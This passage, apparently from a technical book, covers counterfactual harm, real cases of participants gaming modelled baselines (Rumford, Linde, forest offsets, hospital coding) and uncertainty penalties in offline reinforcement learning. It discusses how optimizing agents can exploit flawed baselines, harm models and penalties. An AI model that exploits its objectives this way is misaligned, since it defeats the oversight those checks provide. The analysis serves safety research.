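observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the actual action)

The observed outcome includes the push of the current, and an ordinary world model predicts the effect of changing the heading. The formula is exact if the hidden disturbance adds the same amount under both actions. It is approximately right over short times if the action and the disturbance act as separate smooth forces, because each force affects the other only through the movement it has already caused.

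The experiments used simulators, including ones of a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a robot arm and a container of liquid. After each event, the experimenters restored the same starting state and the same hidden disturbance, such as a miscalibrated motor, and ran three other actions. This gave the true counterfactual outcomes, which they used only for scoring. In those four simulators, ordinary world models explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactuals, and the corrected predictions explained 86–96%. Even a predictor that used the exact simulator, but not the observed outcome, explained only 49–51%. On an underwater vehicle, the method reached 90–94% after training on sixteen times more data.

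In a second test, the task was to find an action that would have reached a given goal in the event that had just occurred. The counterfactual model found such an action in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had access to the simulator but had to average over possible disturbances. This is strong evidence that an observed outcome contains useful information about what else could have happened, at least where the assumption about forces holds.

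The method fails when the assumption does not hold. If a faulty motor delivers only a fraction of each command, the disturbance grows with the command instead of adding a fixed push. For such a fault in the robot hand, the corrected predictions explained at most 11% of the variance, while the uncorrected ones explained 41–42%. The correction also made predictions worse when a disturbance determined whether a robot touched the block it was pushing, even when it used exact averages from the simulator.

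Ordinary records can reveal some of these failures. If outcomes are more spread out under one action than under another, the disturbance cannot be adding the same amount to both. But equal spreads do not show that it does. If the outcome is U under one action and 1 − U under the other, the spreads are identical, yet the correction does worse than ignoring the observed outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* concludes that nobody can certify the method from ordinary records alone. Certification would require a simulator, knowledge of how the disturbance enters, or paired trials while the same disturbance persists.

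Nobody can return a real patient to last month's condition with the same infection and the same chance events. A simulated hospital would allow this, but its programmers would have to choose the coupling, which is how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. A perfect score there would therefore show only that the model had learned their choice.

The additive assumption also poorly suits many questions about harm. If a treatment changed everyone's welfare by the same amount, it would harm either everybody or nobody, and any treatment with a positive average effect would have a harm score of zero. The assumption is more useful when the model predicts a physical quantity that affects welfare unevenly. For example, the same shift in a boat's position could be harmless in open water and disastrous near rocks.

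### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Statisticians and philosophers of causation disagree about whether decisions should depend on a quantity that experiments cannot determine. Richens and colleagues argue that they must, because people care why an outcome occurred, as the choice between treatments 1 and 2 illustrates. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also uses causal models to define harm, as an outcome that falls below a default level of welfare and that the action caused, compared with some alternative. Applying this definition still requires knowing what would have happened to the same individual under the alternative.

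Mueller and Pearl give an example of a treatment with the same trial results for men and women: 49% recover with it and 21% without it. The trial alone shows only that the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of each group. Mueller and Pearl then add records of patients who chose for themselves. Among the men, 70% chose the treatment, and 70% of those recovered. Men who chose the treatment and recovered are therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which equals the recovery rate among treated men in the trial. This means that men who declined the treatment would never have recovered with it. They are 30% of all men, and 70% of them recovered untreated, so the treatment harms 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of men. The same reasoning applied to the women's records shows that it harms no women.

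Dawid and Senn present this example to criticise it, accepting the calculation but rejecting its use. Suppose a doctor does not know what a male patient would have chosen, and requires the probability of benefit to be at least three times the probability of harm, which corresponds to λ = 2 in the formula of Richens and colleagues. Since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21, the doctor withholds the treatment, and 21% of such men recover instead of 49%. A doctor who can ask avoids this problem by giving each man the treatment he would choose, and 70% recover. Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided" for this reason. They also doubt that trial patients and patients who choose for themselves are ever similar enough for their data to be combined in this way. With slightly different records, the calculation gives a range for harm of 0 to 0.12 instead of a single figure.

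Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, say they promote neither the counterfactual nor the interventionist approach to harm, but most of their objections concern the counterfactual one. They define interventionist harm as a treatment lowering a patient's expected utility, given everything relevant the doctor knows about the patient, and trials can measure this. By this definition, treatment 2 does not harm a patient whose allergies are unknown, but it does harm one who has tested positive. They argue that this matches medical practice, where a doctor who prescribes either of two equally effective treatments has met the standard of care. They also point out that when the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will generally let more people die, and nobody can check afterwards whether it prevented the harm it was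 meant to prevent.

Defenders can reply that harm deserves extra weight because some deaths are worse than others. In the choice between treatments 1 and 2, avoiding harm does not cause more deaths, because the survival rates are equal. American courts also consider in malpractice cases whether a patient would have been injured "but for" the doctor's action. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, if liability requires certainty, one can restate the legal test in terms of outcomes under each action: the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it.

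The dispute may be narrower than it appears. Mueller and Pearl object that a rational decision maker should not ignore counterfactuals. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud respond with a general result that the two analyses always agree on whether there is harm, and conclude that both sides will make equivalent decisions "in uncontroversial settings". The case of the man whose preference is unknown seems to fall outside those settings, since a harm weight of 2 reverses the decision.

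Benefit minus harm always equals p − q, which a trial measures, so an agent that weights benefit and harm equally makes the same decision under every coupling. The coupling affects decisions only through the extra weight λ that an agent places on harm. To prove that objectives based on outcomes alone can fail, Richens and colleagues construct models with identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm. Because the outcome statistics are identical, a harm-averse agent cannot determine from outcome data how much harm it is doing.

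When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest in an appendix replacing harm with its upper bound, min(q, 1 − p), which is 0.2 in the example. This keeps the agent within its intended ratio of harm to benefit, but the bound is the same for treatments 1 and 2, so using it loses the distinction that motivated the definition. Assumptions such as monotonicity can narrow the range. Richens and colleagues also note that people reason about counterfactuals without perfect causal models, and they are encouraged by neural networks that produce plausible counterfactuals, such as how a multiple sclerosis patient's brain scan would look without the disease. But a plausible scan is not necessarily the right one for that patient, and no real scan exists for comparison.

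Critics of counterfactual harm have a further argument when an agent searches for low harm scores, because the agent can exploit whatever the data do not settle. The case for counterfactual harm is strongest where someone understands the mechanism independently of the outcome data, as with a treatment known to have no effect on the patients it fails to cure.

### Choosing a treatment from an interval

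A designer who wants to penalise harm without choosing a coupling can work with the whole interval. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) do this in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Utilities*, which Sarvet and Stensrud describe. Their utility gives more weight to sparing a patient whom the treatment would kill than to saving one whom it would cure. The data do not determine which policy is best under such a utility, so they choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one.

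In the example with survival rates of 50% and 80%, the advantage of treating over not treating is 0.3 − λh. At λ = 2, it lies between −0.1 (if h = 0.2) and 0.3 (if h = 0). Treating could therefore be worse than not treating by up to 0.1, and not treating could be worse than treating by up to 0.3, so the rule recommends treatment, as it does for any λ below 3. With only two options, the rule is equivalent to setting h to the midpoint of its interval, 0.1.

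Other reasonable rules give different answers. A rule that compares the lowest possible utilities recommends treatment only if λ is below 1.5, so the two rules disagree at λ = 2. A designer could also put a probability distribution on h, but the decision would depend on that distribution. Sarvet and Stensrud object that this choice adds a subjective element that an interventionist does not need. More data would not resolve the two rules' disagreement at λ = 2, which remains even when both survival rates are known exactly.

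## What happens when people are paid against modelled baselines

Some programmes pay people for the difference between what happened and what a model predicts would have happened otherwise. A forest owner can sell credits for carbon that logging would have released, and a factory can collect money for electricity it would otherwise have used. These payments depend on totals, so the coupling between individual outcomes does not matter. However, any error in the average baseline changes the payment. A baseline that makes the default look worse than it is raises the payment, just as it lowers a harm score.

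Some overpayments are honest forecasting errors that nobody sought or caused. Others occur because participants enrol where the baseline is already wrong in their favour, or change the data the programme uses to compute it. Better forecasting reduces honest errors. It helps less with selective enrolment, because participants can look for the errors that remain, and it does not help when they distort the data.

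### Using more electricity to set the baseline

Demand response programmes pay large electricity users to use less when power is expensive. The grid operator calculates the saving by subtracting the user's metered load from its baseline, or normal load. In 2007 a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined such a programme at ISO New England, the regional grid operator. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, later investigated the mill. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out the facts that the mill's owner, Rumford Paper, admitted.

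The initial baseline was the average power the mill drew from the grid between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on its first five business days in the programme. After that, the baseline was a rolling average that excluded days when the operator had accepted the mill's offer to cut its load. This exclusion was sensible because load should be unusually low on those days, but it also meant that a user whose offers were accepted every day would keep its initial baseline indefinitely.

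The mill needed about 95 megawatts (MW) and normally generated almost all of it on site. On the advice of a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services (CES), it turned its generator down during the measured hours of those five days and bought the missing power. Its load on the grid rose to 30–45 MW just before 7 a.m. and dropped to 5–10 MW just after 6 p.m. Rumford expected the extra power to cost $120,000 and to recover the money within a week. It then ran the generator as usual and offered a reduction every working day at the minimum price, which the market almost always accepted.

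The true baseline is unusually clear in this case because Rumford admitted that it ran the mill and the generator as it had before the five days, and that it never cut its consumption because of the programme. Its metered load was therefore its true baseline, and the true saving was zero. ISO New England paid $3,336,964.63 over about six months for reductions that never took place. The first day's payment was $36,193.37, according to the staff report attached to FERC's *Order to Show Cause and Notice of Proposed Penalty* (2012).

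Rumford neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the $2.8 million it had received and pay a $10 million penalty, but because it was bankrupt, FERC accepted about $3.0 million for both. According to the journalist Tux Turkel, CES maintained that it had broken no rules and that the programme had a design flaw. That dispute is about who was at fault, not whether the savings were real. A second mill in the same programme, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, accepted a $5 million penalty in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), also without admitting or denying the allegations.

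A later case involved more elaborate planning by Linde, an industrial gas company whose Indiana plant can draw up to 330 MW. The grid operator, MISO, ran a programme meant to reduce electricity use. It computed the plant's baseline from days within the previous 45 on which it had not accepted an offer from the plant. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set the baseline for the next 38 days, which gave it a reason to increase its use. From 2020 it also ran some equipment only to use more electricity, and released the resulting gases into the air.

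For example, suppose a plant that would normally draw a steady 200 MW instead draws 238 MW for seven days and 193 MW for the next 38. The baseline is 238 MW, so the measured saving on each of the 38 days is 45 MW. Only 7 MW of that is a real reduction, and the extra consumption in the first week cancels it.

Linde earned about $48.5 million net from the programme between 2017 and 2022, and the utility that submitted its offers received another $7.7 million. Both companies agreed to give up this money, and Linde also agreed to pay a $10.5 million penalty. Neither admitted or denied the violations. FERC's staff treated the load that Linde had planned in advance as the true baseline. This shows that the accepted offers did not change Linde's behaviour, but Linde had made the plan with the payments in mind, so its load might have been different without the programme.

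Participants can also supply the model itself. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient, an energy-efficiency company, to pay $722 million in penalties and give up $410 million in profits. According to a commissioner's statement published by FERC, the company bought sales data from retailers and modelled hypothetical savings by assuming that customers used the products as intended. *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing.

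### Forests that are better than the regional average

California lets polluters meet part of their legal obligations by buying carbon credits, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Most of the credits come from forest owners who promise to store more carbon than they otherwise would. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) examines the credits these owners receive at the start of a project.

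A project's initial credits depend on how much carbon the forest holds now, minus the average it would hold over the next 100 years without the programme. The owner models that average, the baseline, from a plausible logging plan. To prevent extreme claims, the rules do not allow the baseline to fall below a minimum called "common practice", an average for similar forests in the region. Badgley and colleagues found that 89% of projects had a baseline within 5% of this minimum. According to one project's documents, its developers used linear optimisation to bring the baseline as close to the minimum as possible. The regional average therefore determined most of the credits.

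That average can be accurate for a region but wrong for a particular forest. In the Southern Cascades, the rules combine three areas of mixed conifer forest that hold about 151, 121 and 101 tonnes per acre, for a regional average of 122. The owner of a typical forest in the first area can claim that it would decline to 122 tonnes per acre without payment, and earn about 29 credits per acre before other adjustments. Projects in this region cluster in the area with the most carbon.

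In an extreme case in New Mexico, a project with mostly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled in a category for dry woodland, for which the rules set common practice at zero. It earned 4.4 million credits. Badgley and colleagues compared it with forests of similar species and found that its carbon stock was below average, so it should have earned none. California later raised the common practice figure for that category to 8.74 tonnes per acre, but the project had enrolled under the earlier rules.

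To estimate the error across the programme, Badgley and colleagues matched the tree species in each project to forest types in the national forest inventory. They calculated a new average from inventory plots of the same type in the same region, then recalculated the credits, assuming owners would again choose the lowest baseline allowed. They had enough data for 65 projects with 102.1 million credits. The estimated net excess was 30.0 million credits, or 29.4% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 20.1% to 37.8%. Far more projects received too many credits than too few.

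This is strong evidence that the regional averages favoured the forests that enrolled, but weaker evidence about anyone's intentions. Only owners of forests with more carbon than the average earn initial credits, so carbon-rich forests would be overrepresented even if every owner believed the average was fair. The programme also meant to reward owners for protecting such forests. Badgley and colleagues did not try to determine what each owner would have done without payment, so their estimate covers only one source of error.

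Nobody had used the new averages to issue credits, so no owner could have chosen a forest because of a mistake in them. They work like the fresh estimate that exposes the optimizer's curse. They would lose this advantage if California adopted them as the official baseline, because owners could then start to select forests that differ from the average for their species.

California adopted regional averages partly because earlier offset programmes let developers argue for a separate baseline for each project, and they often exaggerated. Standard rules limit exaggeration, but the rules themselves contain errors, which every landowner can look for by comparing the rules with what they know about their own land. Badgley and colleagues suggest using narrower categories, discounting credits to allow for expected selection, and monitoring to catch errors before they affect millions of credits.

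### Forecasts of deforestation

Other projects earn credits by protecting tropical forests that would supposedly have been cleared. The developer forecasts deforestation before the project begins, and the credits depend on the gap between forecast and actual deforestation. Badgley and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by West and colleagues, which found that Brazilian projects were systematically over-credited because standardised baselines did not represent local conditions.

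*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West et al., 2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries. It estimated each site's true baseline with a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen to resemble the site. Deforestation observed in those areas after the project began was used to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and where a project had, the reduction was substantially smaller than claimed. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that 18 of the sites had enough published information about their baselines for a closer comparison.

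The results do not show why the forecasts were too high, because two different explanations would produce the same gap between forecast and control. If deforestation slowed across a whole country for political or economic reasons, every earlier forecast would be too high through honest error. Developers could also have chosen sites or reference areas that made the threat look worse.

Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) rejects the findings as unreliable. Verra runs a registry that lists such projects, so it has an interest in the result. One objection is that the registry then held 93 projects, while West et al. claimed to analyse 26 and omitted two of those. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to all projects, but it does not explain why the projects studied did so much worse than forecast. A synthetic control is also a modelled baseline,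 and it can be wrong if the comparison areas faced different pressures from the project site. Its advantages over the developer's forecast are that it uses observed deforestation and does not determine what the developer is paid.

### Expected deaths in hospitals

Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths, so regulators often compare a hospital's deaths with an expected number. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of death from age and recorded conditions, and the sum of these risks is the expected number of deaths. This baseline describes how similar patients would fare at a typical hospital, not without treatment.

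A hospital can change its modelled baseline by changing what it records. Suppose a model assigns a 20% risk of death to patients with heart failure and 5% to everyone else. Of a hospital's 100 patients, 30 have heart failure and 10 die.

| Patients recorded with heart failure | Expected deaths | Actual deaths ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (some cases missed) | 8.0 | 1.25 |
| 30 (correct) | 9.5 | 1.05 |
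| 40 (doubtful cases included) | 11.0 | 0.91 |

The hospital moves from worse than expected to better than expected without treating anyone differently. The first ten additional diagnoses correct an honest error, but the hospital exploits the model by adding the next ten. A regulator who sees only the total would have to check a sample of the patients' records to tell these changes apart. Refitting the model would help only partly, because the estimated risk for heart failure would fall if many hospitals recorded doubtful cases, but a single hospital has little effect on a national model.

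Hospitals can also choose their patients. Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York published surgical death rates, outcomes became much worse for severely ill patients, because hospitals had a reason to operate on healthier ones. They also noted that hospitals could select patients by traits that predict a good outcome but analysts cannot see.

### Rewarding hospitals for what treatment adds

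*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem with a principal-agent model. A regulator chooses how to reward a hospital, and the hospital then chooses whom to treat. The default is no treatment, and regret is again the average shortfall from the best policy, which here is to treat every patient who would benefit.

If the regulator rewards the average outcome of treated patients, the hospital treats only the group with the best outcomes after treatment, even if those patients would have done better without it. Regret then has no upper limit. Subtracting each patient's expected untreated outcome removes the reason to treat people whom treatment harms, but the hospital still treats only the group that benefits most, because treating anyone else would lower its average. If the regulator rewards the total gain instead of the average, the hospital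 treats everyone who benefits, and regret is zero.

This last result assumes that the regulator's baseline is unbiased and that the hospital knows nothing relevant that the regulator does not. Write x for what the regulator can see about a patient and u for what only the hospital can see. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average outcomes with and without treatment. The hospital's expected reward for treating a patient is

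μ₁(x, u) − μ₀(x) = [μ₁(x, u) − μ₀(x, u)] + [μ₀(x, u) − μ₀(x)]

The first bracket is the true effect of treatment, and the second is the error in the baseline for this patient. The error averages to zero over all patients who look alike to the regulator, but the hospital can choose among them.

For example, suppose the regulator sees a group of patients with a 60% chance of survival untreated. The hospital knows that half are sturdy and have an 80% chance, while the rest are frail and have a 40% chance. Treatment changes these chances to 70% and 55%. Measured against the 60% baseline, treating a sturdy patient earns the hospital a reward of 0.10, although it lowers survival by 0.10. Treating a frail patient costs the hospital 0.05, although it raises survival by 0.15. The hospital therefore treats only the sturdy patients, whom treatment harms, even though the baseline is correct on average.

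Regret is at most the average size of the baseline error, which we can call g. The hospital makes the wrong choice for a patient only if the error is at least as large as the effect of treatment, so the loss from each wrong choice is no larger than the error. Wang and colleagues state a looser limit of 2g and give cases in which regret comes arbitrarily close to g. In the example, g is 0.20 and regret is 0.125.

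They also calculated the effects using data on 7,264 patients from a stroke trial, comparing a high dose of heparin plus aspirin with aspirin alone. They fitted a linear model to the trial data and treated its predictions as the true outcomes. Under that model, 1,360 patients would benefit from heparin. The table gives the average change in an outcome score, which ranges from −4 to 3, compared with giving everyone aspirin alone.

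| What the hospital is rewarded for | Average change | Share given heparin |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of treated patients | 0.00004 | 0.01% |
| Average gain over the baseline | 0.00013 | 0.01% |
| Total gain, baseline uses all 20 patient traits | 0.025 | 18.7% |
| Total gain, baseline is the same for everyone | −0.049 | 48.3% |
| Total gain, baseline uses demographic data only | −0.064 | 50.4% |

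With a baseline that ignores differences between patients, the reward leads the hospital to treat about half of them and leaves patients worse off on average than if it had treated nobody. Adding demographic data to the baseline makes the result worse, so a more detailed baseline isn't always safer. Regret falls substantially when the regulator uses the most important traits, which are fewer than half of the total. These results describe a perfectly calculating hospital under a fitted model, not the behavior of real hospitals.

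If the regulator estimated the baseline from the hospital's own untreated patients, the hospital could distort those data too, as in the earlier example of mild and severe cases.

### What carries over to trained agents

The same incentive applies to people and agents because it does not depend on their motives. A landowner can enrol a carbon-rich forest without knowing that the regional average is wrong, just as an agent can spoil its baseline data without planning to.

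The analysis of hidden information also applies when an agent chooses its actions from camera images or full medical notes while a separate harm model uses only a few recorded variables. Like the hospital, the agent then has information that the model lacks, so an unbiased baseline isn't enough to prevent exploitation. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the harm model everything the agent can observe, or by hiding from the agent what the harm model can't use. Hiding information also prevents the agent from using it to help people.

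Human participants, however, have doubts and expenses. Rumford's managers repeatedly asked CES whether the plan was legitimate, and they had to spend money before they earned any. Such doubts don't restrain a policy training in a world model unless its objective includes them, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. People also adapt slowly. California had credited 74 forest projects of this kind by September 2020, nine years after it first published the rules, whereas a training run can compare many more policies than that in a day. So if firms have used a baseline for years without exploiting it, that is weak evidence that it would withstand an optimizer.

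FERC had legal tools that have no direct equivalent in training. Its staff took sworn testimony about what the mill would have done, recovered money, and imposed penalties that may deter other firms. A fine affects an agent's policy only if it changes the objective or leads a developer to retrain the agent. Investigators of an agent would have to rely on its records and on simulations, but they could rerun its policy under many conditions, which is impossible with a paper mill. Even with its legal powers, FERC did not settle with Rumford until five years after the payments stopped.

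## Uncertainty penalties in model-based reinforcement learning

The most common defence against model exploitation is an uncertainty penalty, an amount subtracted from the predicted reward wherever the world model seems unreliable. Researchers developed these penalties for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. A hospital with patient records is often in this position. If its model is wrong about a treatment, no new data will correct the mistake before doctors start using the policy.

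### The recipe

The designer first trains an ensemble of neural networks, often about five, on the same records but with different random starting weights. The networks make similar predictions where they all have many records to fit, but they tend to differ where records are few, because their predictions there depend more on the starting weights. The disagreement u(s, a) measures this difference for a state s and an action a, for example as the largest gap between one network's prediction and the ensemble's average.

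The policy then trains on simulated episodes as usual, except that the reward at each step is

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here λ is the weight on uncertainty, not the weight on harm as in earlier sections.

Suppose five networks predict a patient's chance of recovery under a familiar treatment and a new one, and λ is 1.

| Treatment | Five predictions | Average | u | Average − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
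| New | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, the agent chooses the new treatment. With any λ above 0.15/0.24 ≈ 0.63, it chooses the familiar one. If the true recovery rate is 70% for the familiar treatment and 65% for the new one, the penalty prevents a mistake. If the new treatment's true rate is 85%, the penalty lowers the recovery rate by 15 percentage points. It is impossible to tell from the records which is the case.

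### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proved that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return if u is large enough. As before, J(π) is the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its predicted return. Imagine running the policy in the model for the first j steps and in reality from then on, and call the expected return W_j. W₀ is the true return, and W_j approaches the predicted return as j grows. Going from W_j to W_{j+1} changes a single step, whose next state now comes from the model instead of reality. Let G(s, a) be the resulting change in the average true value of the next state. Adding up all the steps gives

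Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ Σ γᵗG(s_t, a_t) ]

where the average runs over episodes simulated in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of a state lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). G is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states. Suppose u(s, a) is never smaller than that distance, and set λ = γ/(1 − γ). Then

J(π) ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ(r(s_t, a_t) − λu(s_t, a_t)) ]

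The right-hand side is the return that the policy earns with the penalised reward.

At an effective horizon of 11, λ is 10. If u is 0.01 at every step, the penalties add up to 11 × 10 × 0.01 = 1.1, close to the bound of 1 in the safe-horizon calculation for the same error. That bound uses the model's largest error anywhere, while the penalty depends only on the states and actions the policy reaches in the model.

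A second guarantee compares the learned policy with any other. Write ε(π) for the expected discounted sum of u over a simulated episode. If π̂ has the highest penalised return, then for every policy π

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − λε(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − λε(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

The first step is the lower bound, the second holds because π̂ maximises the penalised return, and the third holds because the model's error for π is at most λε(π) in either direction. Without a penalty, the same reasoning gives only

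J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − λε(π) − λε(π̂)

Without an uncertainty penalty, the bound on how much worse the learned policy can do than a comparison policy depends partly on the model's uncertainty about the learned policy, for which the model may have had little relevant data. With the penalty, the bound depends only on uncertainty about the comparison policy. If that policy is the one followed by the doctors whose decisions produced the records, the uncertainty should be small, so the learned policy should do at most slightly worse than they did.

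This is an instance of pessimism, choosing actions by a low but plausible estimate of their value. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) proves a bound of the same form, in which the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) studied VI-LCB, an algorithm for problems with finitely many states whose penalty shrinks as the number of records grows. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likens MOPO's penalty to VI-LCB's. The error of an estimated transition falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of records, so an action with four records should get five times the penalty of an action with 100. These results mean that the records have to cover one good policy well, but not every policy an optimizer might try.

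All of these guarantees fail if u is too small. Suppose all five networks make the same mistake and predict a recovery rate of 0.84 to 0.86 under the new treatment. Its u is then 0.01, the same as for the familiar treatment, so no value of λ changes the choice. The supposed lower bound is 0.84, but the true rate may be 0.65. The guarantees also concern the return of one policy, whereas a harm score subtracts that return from the default's return. A low estimate of the default's return is dangerous because it understates the harm.

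### MOPO and MOReL

The practical version of MOPO uses a different u from the one in the proof. Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Part of this value reflects real randomness in the environment, so MOPO also penalises actions with random outcomes even when the model predicts their odds well. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they choose λ by experiment.

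MOPO was tested on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots, including a "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO averaged 36.7 over 12 datasets. Model-based policy optimization, the method by Janner and colleagues that MOPO builds on, has no penalty and averaged 23.5. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, on which MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalised method scored 56.0, and a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 111.9.

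Another experiment shows when the penalty matters. Yu and colleagues used records of a half-cheetah running to train a policy to jump, and records of a four-legged "ant" walking straight ahead to train a policy to walk at a 30-degree angle. The table compares average returns on these tasks and on two ordinary ones.

| Task | MOPO's penalty | Disagreement penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, same task as the records | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
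| Walker, same task as the records | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Ant, walking at an angle | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the half-cheetah on its original task, but without it the policies failed on both new tasks. Over six training runs, the jumping returns had a standard deviation of 5,625 without a penalty, compared with 144 for MOPO, so an unpenalised policy could do well or terribly. MOPO earned more than the best jump in the records, which earned 1,809, so the penalty did not confine the policy to recorded behaviour. The ant learned to walk at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90.

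Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the program computes the largest difference between any two networks' predictions for a state and action. If the difference exceeds the threshold, the simulated episode moves permanently to a state called HALT, which has a negative reward. In the first example above, a threshold of 0.1 would send the new treatment to HALT but not the familiar one. A gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, but a policy can't return from HALT. Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far MOReL's policy can fall short of the best one, and show that no offline algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case.

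*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated episodes in the same way, but gives the final state a reward of zero. If a harm-averse agent's objective counts harm as a negative reward, the agent would gain by entering this state whenever it expects more harm than benefit from continuing. The penalty would then attract the agent to situations that the model cannot predict reliably.

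Later methods score much higher on D4RL. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) compares methods by their average score over 12 datasets. The highest average is 83.6, for VIPO, which also uses a penalty. MOPO averages 70.3, almost twice the figure in its own paper, so scores from different evaluations are not comparable. The methods are similar enough that *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty, MOReL's final state and a third method's training rule in one framework.

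These scores also benefit from information that an offline learner would not have. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. To choose λ this way, a hospital would have to test policies on its patients.

### How well uncertainty tracks error

A penalty can only be as good as its estimate of the model's error. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several estimates with the real error. In the first test, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on data from other policies. In the second, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' simulated steps in the true environment to find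 the model's error at each step. The table gives rank correlations, which equal 1 if an estimate u puts all the errors in the right order and 0 if it is uninformative.

| Estimate of uncertainty | Half-cheetah, other data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
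| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The first three estimates contain information about where the model is wrong, but on the half-cheetah they contain less for exploiting policies, which are the ones a penalty has to stop. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the errors these policies exploit needs further work. They also found that the better estimates can assign low uncertainty to states far from the records, which helps where the model generalises correctly but is dangerous where it does not.

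A correlation is much weaker than a bound because it allows exceptions, which optimisation tends to select. The ordinary correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the error was 0.52 for exploiting policies on the half-cheetah. Suppose the same figure held for errors in the predicted returns of whole policies. The best linear penalty would then leave errors with √(1 − 0.52²) ≈ 85% of their original standard deviation. Among 100 equally good policies with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.5, the best-scoring one would be overrated by about 1.07 on average, compared with 1.25 without a penalty. A larger λ would lower the average score but would not improve the ranking. The policies in Lu and colleagues' second test had trained without a penalty. The correlation could be lower still for policies trained with one, because that training selects for errors the penalty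 misses.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Disagreement measures how much the predictions depend on random differences between the networks, but not errors that come from the records they all share. Suppose doctors have given a new treatment mostly to healthier patients, and the records do not say who was healthy. Every network will then overestimate the treatment's effect. With more records of the same kind, the networks agree more closely on the wrong figure, so the penalty shrinks towards zero while the error stays the same. The networks will also agree on a baseline that is too low if the only untreated patients in the records are severe cases.

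Networks in an ensemble often disagree about actions that are missing from the records. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on data from a choice between two options, where nobody had tried the second. The networks disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second option as about the first. This is encouraging for untried treatments, but it does not help with treatments that the records cover in a misleading way.

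An ensemble reveals even less about how a patient's outcomes under two actions are coupled. In the example from Richens and colleagues, if every network uses the Gumbel-max rule, they all give treatment 2 a harm score of zero, so their disagreement is also zero.

### Failure with a perfect model

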